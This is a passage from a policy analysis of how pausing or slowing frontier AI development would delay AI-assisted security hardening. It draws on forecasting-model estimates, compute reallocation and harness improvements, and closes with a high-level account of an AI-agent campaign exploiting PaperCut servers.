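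A volunteer with a backlog of reports would make as many repairs even if 29 percent fewer reports came in. But some defenders have no backlog. Mozilla employs people to fix the flaws it finds in Firefox, so if it found 29 percent fewer, it would probably fix about 29 percent fewer. A pause would therefore postpone more repairs at well-staffed companies than at small projects.

### Delays from milder measures

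Most of the measures now under discussion would slow AI much less than a 12-month pause. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Eli Lifland works, has estimated how long several of them would postpone later milestones. The waiting-period and pretraining figures come from Lifland, and the figure for a cap on research computing comes from Larsen and Dean. The last column multiplies each delay by the 0.29 from the example:

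| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Hardening postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one company's pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Less than a day |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | 4 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 8 days |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | 2.5 weeks |
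| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 1–1.5 months |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for making models more capable | Very rapid self-improvement by AI | 1 year | 3.5 months |

The estimate for the longer waiting period generously assumes that the period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to an AI system. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

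None of these milestones is about security, so the last column is only a rough guide. Its figures for waiting periods are probably too high, because defenders may get each new model immediately and would lose time only on later models, which would have been developed more slowly.

The table may be too optimistic about the pretraining delay. The delay might set AI as a whole back only two or three days, but customers could get Anthropic's next model six weeks late. A security team that used only Anthropic's models would then postpone about 12 days of hardening, unless it switched to a competitor's model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. A commenter there points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities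 to safety work. That could slow the company more than the six-week delay does, and the estimate of two or three days doesn't include it.

Comparing the measures, elifland and romeo conclude that a cap on research computing slows progress immediately, while a waiting period works over the longer term. They would ideally combine the two. A cap would therefore delay defenders' next model sooner, though it would also free computing power that defenders could use.

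### How the forecasting model works

*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) divides the future of AI research into three stages. The first ends when AI can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. To estimate that date, the forecasters extend the trend in how long a coding task AI can complete, as measured by the research organization METR. They have to guess how long a task AI must complete before it can replace the whole staff. They then adjust the date for factors such as slower growth in computing power and the help AI already gives researchers.

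In the second stage, AI acquires what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and good experiments and to learn from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher, which is the "full automation of AI research" in the table. In the third stage, AI systems improve their successors without human help. Progress can then keep accelerating if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, progress may slow until companies get more computing power. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions, and most of the delays in the table are medians of widely spread results.

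The pretraining delay has so little effect because, in most of the simulations, most progress comes from better software rather than larger training runs. A company that postpones one training run for six weeks loses little progress if its researchers keep experimenting.

A waiting period slows AI research itself. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They consider these delays small, and explain that research would continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. Still, both delays are more than twice as long as the wait, probably because delaying one AI model also delays its successor.

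The forecasters don't claim the model is fully reliable. Only some of its settings come from data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses". In December 2025, Lifland's version gave a median date of late 2030 for automated coding. He moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, with a one-in-ten chance that it would take until 2085 or later. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model's timing for automated coding more than its predictions for the period afterward, and the estimated delays depend a lot on that later period.

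The forecasts have also changed quickly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the original method, including that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to fully automated coding. They added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. That August, Kokotajlo expected AI to match the best human researchers sooner than his colleagues did, but even he gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

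Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November, the whole team thought it would probably happen in 2027. The main reason was a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as AI had in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

A pause of a given length sets defenders back more when AI is progressing faster. If AI now advances twice as fast as before, a 12-month pause postpones what used to be two years of improvement. At the earlier pace, two years would raise the share of hard patches that are correct from 60 percent to between 80 and 94 percent. Between 25 and 36 percent of the correct patches would then need a newer model. That is higher than the 14 to 22 percent for one year, but below the 0.5 in the example.

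*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a much simpler model, in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A year of half-speed growth in computing power would therefore produce six months of progress. Defenders' models would end the year six months behind, and multiplying that delay by the example's 0.29 gives a shortfall of 1.7 months. The paper acknowledges that one of its assumptions is contestable because it rules out AI continuing to accelerate through better software alone. The AI Futures Project considers that possibility, so the two models can give very different delays for the same policy.

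All of these estimates also assume that development would go smoothly without a slowdown. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented some of these setbacks, defenders would lose less time than the estimates suggest. This argument supports pacing, but not a complete halt.

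### What would change the shortfall

A pause would free computing power that now goes into building stronger models. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, companies could use about 2.7 times as much computing power to run existing models for customers. The share of computing power for research that doesn't make models more capable would rise from 4 to 11 percent, and some of that could go to security. Under the simplest option in Lifland and colleagues' August proposals, a temporary pause, a government could require companies to use all their computing power to run models.

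Searching for more flaws would not help the volunteer, who already has too many reports. The extra capacity would be more useful for reproducing suspected flaws, testing patches in several ways and writing tests for old code. Companies would sell that capacity to whoever paid most unless someone directed it to this work. A government that ordered the pause could reserve a share for maintainers and water companies, much as OpenAI already subsidizes access for some of them.

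Lifland and colleagues' second option would reserve perhaps 25 percent of computing power for safety work and make companies publish nearly all of the resulting code and outputs. If this share included searches for software flaws, the government would need to exempt unfixed flaws from publication.

Engineers could also make existing models more useful by building better harnesses. Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies, says that Claude Opus 4.5 became dramatically more useful in late 2025 because of changes to its harness, not because of the model's release. He also found it very difficult to build a good harness himself. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that rapid improvement has left several gaps, or overhangs, that slower improvement would give AI companies time to close. Thompson makes this argument even though he distrusts most of the safety arguments for pacing.

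If better harnesses halved *s* for hard flaws and for rewriting, the total would fall from 0.29 to about 0.18, and a 12-month pause would leave a shortfall of 2.1 months. That much improvement is possible in some kinds of work. When Intel let two models see test results as they translated C to Rust, the stronger model's lead halved. But a harness can't help with everything, and on the hardest patches, spending more on existing agents brought little improvement.

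A pause also postpones less hardening for people who would have received new models late or not at all. Suppose the volunteer relies on open-weight models, which are about six months behind the frontier. If the developers of those models keep catching up during a 12-month pause but stop when they reach the frozen frontier, the volunteer misses out on improvements only in the second half. With the example's values, that is a shortfall of about 1.7 months, compared with 3.5 for a large company that gets every new model immediately. If open-weight developers ignored the pause, the volunteer might lose almost nothing.

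A pause that also stopped people from using existing models would be far worse for defenders, and *s* for AI-assisted work would be close to one. If Mozilla went from its April 2026 rate of fixing Firefox flaws back to its typical monthly rate in 2025, it would fix about 94 percent fewer. But April was an exceptional month, and AI accounts for only part of the increase. Even so, 0.9 is a reasonable value of *s* for this kind of ban, though it is probably far too high for a pause on training. A 12-month ban would then postpone nearly 11 months of hardening, while criminals could keep using any open-weight model they had already downloaded.

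### What attackers could still do

The August attacks on PaperCut, the print-management software used by many schools, show how much attackers can do without a frontier model. The attacker's AI agents used OpenAI's Codex as the harness and a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG MF* (2026) gives a detailed timeline of the attacks.

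PaperCut released emergency patches on August 27 for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026). On the afternoon of August 31, the operator of the AI agents downloaded the company's advisory and the software versions from before and after the patch. Comparing the two versions showed what PaperCut had changed. The operator developed exploits, tested them on patched and unpatched servers, and built a small practice network with eight invented users. Meanwhile, the agents compiled a list of possible targets.

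The first real break-in, in Australia, came that evening. When the full campaign began the next morning, the agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end they had broken into at least 440 servers and collected login details from 280 of them. At one American high school, they took complete control of the network within seven minutes of the first break-in.

A pause on frontier training in August would not have stopped any of this, because the operator already had the model and the harness. The victims also didn't need a stronger model to protect themselves, because the patches had been available for four days when the attack began. Most organizations take far longer than that to install a patch.

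The formula counts only postponed repairs, so it also leaves out the chance that someone attacks in the meantime and the head start that defenders would lose if open-weight developers kept improving their models during a pause. But a pause would keep attackers from getting abilities that no existing model has, as long as no other developer reproduced them.

Ordinary precautions limited the damage. GreyNoise saw the operator take complete control of only 12 of the 395 organizations it identified, though the operator hadn't yet tried to go further with many of the others. A Cloudflare filter that blocks suspicious web traffic stopped the attack on at least one target. One of the operator's three ways of taking complete control worked only where the victim had not patched two flaws from 2021.
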